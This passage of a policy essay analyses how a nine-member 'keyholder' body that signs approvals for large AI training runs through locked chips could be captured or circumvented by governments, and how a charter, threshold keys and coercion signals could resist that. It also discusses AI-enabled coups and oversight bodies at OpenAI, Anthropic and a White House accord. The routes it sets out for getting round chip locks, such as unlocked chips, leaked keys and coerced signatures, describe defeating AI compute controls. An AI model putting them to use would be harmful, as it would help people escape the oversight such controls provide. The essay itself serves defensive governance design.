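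Waiting for vacancies takes longer after the revisions. A party that controlled all three appointing bodies and started with no loyal keyholders would need seven years instead of five to be able to approve a run alone. It could still gain a veto in three years. A party that controlled only one of the bodies would fill a seat every three years and need six to nine years to gain a veto.

The draft is just as weak against the other methods:

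| Method | Why the draft fails | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the charter | A party with two thirds of parliament can change anything | All three appointing bodies must agree, including to changes in this rule |
| Holding elections for keyholders | The government can draw up the list of candidates | An independent body tests candidates before the vote |
| Shortening terms or setting an age limit | Parliament can retire all nine at once | Changes apply only to later appointees |
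| Dismissal | The draft does not say who decides | A panel of foreign judges, drawn by lot, decides |
| Prosecution | One police force can arrest all nine | No more than two keyholders live in any one country |
| Taking away powers | Parliament can raise the size limit until no run needs approval | Raising the limit takes seven keyholders |
| Ignoring objections from abroad | No outside body can suspend a change | A named foreign court can do so within days |
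| Leaving loyalists behind after an election defeat | They keep their seats and their veto | The panel can remove keyholders whose appointment broke the rules |

The size limit can't stay fixed. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, a run below the limit may become dangerous, so the keyholders should be able to lower the limit with fewer signatures than they need to raise it.

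### How keys differ from court rulings

When keyholders refuse a run, they do not need officials to carry out their decision, whereas courts often do. As long as the hardware works as intended, the government cannot get around a refusal by ordering the police to ignore it.

How long that would be depends on who has the chips. Petrie designed his off-switch mainly against a secret private project with about a billion dollars, and treats a state that possesses the chips as the more ambitious case. A government that controls a data centre has engineers, time and no need to hide. It could also fill the building with chips that have no lock, or order the manufacturer to build the next generation with different keys.

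Petrie would fix the public key in each chip's circuit during manufacture, so that nobody could change it later. This protects the keyholders from a government that wants to issue keys to somebody else. But it also makes ordinary succession harder, because a keyholder leaves every year and the keys on existing chips can't be changed.

One solution is to divide a single private key into nine shares, any seven of which can together produce a valid signature. When a keyholder leaves, the others can create nine new shares for the new group without modifying the chips. Seven people who kept old shares from the same period could still sign, so outgoing keyholders should destroy their shares in front of witnesses.

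Under this arrangement, captured keyholders could do more lasting damage than captured judges. Seven of them could combine their shares and give the government the whole private key. A later government could replace all seven but not get the key back, so the only complete repair would be new chips. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches, which would at least limit how many chips a single leak affects.

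Captured keyholders can approve training runs as well as refuse them. When a captured court upholds an unlawful decree, other officials still have to apply it, and some may decline, but the chips start as soon as captured keyholders approve a run. However, Petrie's calculations assume one or two licences a day, so a three-month run would need fresh approval many times. That would give an outside court a chance to intervene before the run finishes.

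### How AI could shorten the delay

The years of delay that staggered terms provide may be worth less when AI is advancing quickly. Forethought expects advanced systems could do a month's or even a year's worth of human thinking in a day. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson gives two reasons why AI could make it easier for a head of state to remove checks one by one. A leader who has powerful AI and keeps it from opponents gains an advantage in political manoeuvring. He also needs fewer people to help him, so he has to convince fewer people with a plausible justification.

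AI could help a government find shortcuts like those in Hungary and Poland, or an old mistake in a keyholder's tax return, though it cannot make a nine-year term end sooner. One approved run might also give the government a system so capable that the government no longer needs a second approval. In that case, the first few votes would matter more than the majority the government could expect in year seven.

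The charter can give the keyholders and the opposition access to AI systems as good as the government's. Forethought also points out that leaders might think about seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, a charter could prevent an attempt just by making success doubtful.

### When keyholders are silent, missing or coerced

Under a 7-of-9 rule, three keyholders who do not answer block approval just as three who refuse would. This is acceptable for a new training run, because the developer can wait. It would be dangerous for chips that already run hospitals or banks and need their approval renewed every few months.

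Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend rules already in force, and they discuss how many it should take. If one is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public while it secretly extends the old ones for its own data centres. Chips could report which version they run, but a state might claim that some had been lost in transit. If the number is too high, a small group could threaten to let everything expire. The same trade-off applies to the nine keyholders, again with a 30 percent chance of capture for each:

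| Signatures needed to extend an approval | Chance that captured keyholders can extend it alone | Chance that they can let it expire |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 54% |

Five is a reasonable compromise. It would be safer still if ordinary uses never depended on the keyholders. Aarne and Petrie propose a baseline that would always allow small computations, which they compare to a bill of rights. They suggest that chips used only to run finished models could fall back on a similar baseline. Captured keyholders then couldn't threaten to cut off ordinary uses, and honest ones could refuse a dangerous run without disrupting those uses. But Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into the first versions of the hardware.

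A keyholder may also disappear, fall ill or lose a key. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each one gives the police another place to search. If a keyholder is out of contact for two weeks, a substitute drawn by lot from a list of qualified people should take over until the keyholder returns. Without substitutes, a government could block every run by keeping three people out of reach.

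Coercion is harder to guard against, because a signature given under threat is mathematically identical to a free one. The charter could require two rounds of signatures a week apart, which gives colleagues time to notice that somebody is missing. Each keyholder could have a second code that produces an invalid signature. If the chips receive the signatures only after the second round, the person making the threats would not find out for a week that the signature was invalid. Signatures from a keyholder in detention should not count. Since no country is home to more than two keyholders, no government acting alone could arrest enough of them to force an approval or a veto.

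### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's trust

Two AI companies have already given outsiders power over their leaders. In November 2023, a six-member non-profit board controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and no investor could dismiss the board's members. On 17 November, four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who also sat on the board, and said he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave.

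Within five days Altman had his job back and three of the four had agreed to give up their seats. His supporters say the board made a serious mistake and barely explained it, and a law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required dismissal. Whoever was right, the board had every legal power it needed and lost because the staff and the computers could go elsewhere. Keyholders would be in a stronger position because their refusal would not depend on the developer's staff. But they would still lose if the developer could move its work to chips without a lock.

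Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, set up a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic, the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A special class of stock lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to work through a board much like the one that failed at OpenAI.

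In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described an unusual amendment rule that lets a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trustees, with the required share growing over time. This makes early mistakes easy to correct and protects the trust better as the technology becomes more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders could not judge the rule without knowing the percentages, and that a few large investors might reach them easily.

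Anthropic's plan to list its shares, made public in October 2026, changes who holds the votes. Strategic partners will mostly own shares without general voting rights (International Business Times Australia, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*), which may reduce the danger from large investors. But a company belonging to the seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

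Anthropic's filing calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. They may well be better guardians than investors looking for a quick profit, but the trust is also meant to check the founders, and it does so less effectively if they need only their own employees to overrule it. The founders' special share lapses after a 450-day transition, which begins if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days in a row.

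### The auditors in the White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a one-page safety accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

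Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company chooses who will examine it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for internal controls in place, so an auditor may start before there is an agreed standard to check against.

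| | OpenAI's board in 2023 | Anthropic's trust | The accord's auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The board | The trustees, after consulting the company | The company under audit |
| Who can change the rules | The board | Large majorities of stockholders | The companies |
| What the body can stop | Any company decision, on paper | Nothing directly | Nothing |
| What happens if it stays silent | The company carries on | The company carries on | The company carries on |

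Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, and those audits are still useful. But the law punishes false accounts, while an AI company that dislikes its auditor's findings can look for a more agreeable firm. In October 2026, California passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which could keep out the worst ones.

If the government picked the auditors instead, it could use them against a company whose leaders had criticised it. It would be better to choose each auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms and appoint it for a fixed period. The company could end the contract early only if an outside panel agreed, and the auditor would send its findings to a public body as well as to the company's board.

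### Two objections

Courts are a loose analogy for keyholders. Judges apply existing law to mostly past events and hear both sides, whereas keyholders would have to predict what a system that does not yet exist might do. Companies and foreign states would also try to capture keyholders, and they may prefer bribery or theft to changing the law.

The history of courts is a good guide to how people gain control of appointments, dismissals and budgets, because those work in much the same way for any small body with a large power. It is little help in judging whether nine keyholders would make good decisions. Designers could learn more about that from bodies that make technical judgments under uncertainty, such as nuclear regulators and the committees that approve medicines.

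The other objection is that a body that is hard to capture is also hard to correct. Suppose all nine keyholders are honest, but each wrongly refuses a safe run one time in five, independently of the others. If a run needs 5 of 9 approvals, they would block 2 percent of safe runs. If it needs 7 of 9, they would block 26 percent. Requiring many approvals for new restrictions can instead leave the rules too lax. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver must agree to a new restriction, the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are, and adding approvers makes this worse.

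No charter can avoid this trade-off, but some rules make it less severe. A refused developer should receive reasons and be able to apply again after a month. High thresholds should apply only to the largest runs. The charter could also copy the rising amendment threshold of Anthropic's trust. The charter would then be fairly easy to fix in its first years, when people discover its mistakes, but it would also be easiest to attack in those years.

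### Questions to ask about a charter

1. How many keyholders can approve a run, and how many can block one?
2. How many appointers must one party control to reach each of these numbers, and could it win them in a single election?
3. Who can amend the charter, and does the amendment rule also cover changes to itself?
4. What happens to the threshold if the number of seats changes?
5. How many seats fall vacant between two elections, and who fills them if the appointer misses the deadline?
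6. Do sitting keyholders keep their posts if the body's name, tasks, term length or age limit changes?
7. Who can accuse a keyholder, who decides, and does the keyholder go on signing in the meantime?
8. How many keyholders could one government arrest, or cut off from their bank accounts?
9. Who decides which runs need approval, and who pays for the keyholders' work?
10. What do the chips do when an approval expires, and how many signatures does it take to extend one?
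11. How can a keyholder signal coercion, and how long do signatures take to have effect?
12. Who controls the buildings where the chips are, and who chooses the keys for the next generation of chips?
13. What happens to a keyholder's share of the private key when the keyholder leaves?
14. Who outside the country can suspend a disputed change, how quickly, and what does a government lose by ignoring the order?
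15. If the body falls anyway, who can remove the captured keyholders, and what happens to the runs they approved?
16. How can people lawfully correct an honest mistake?
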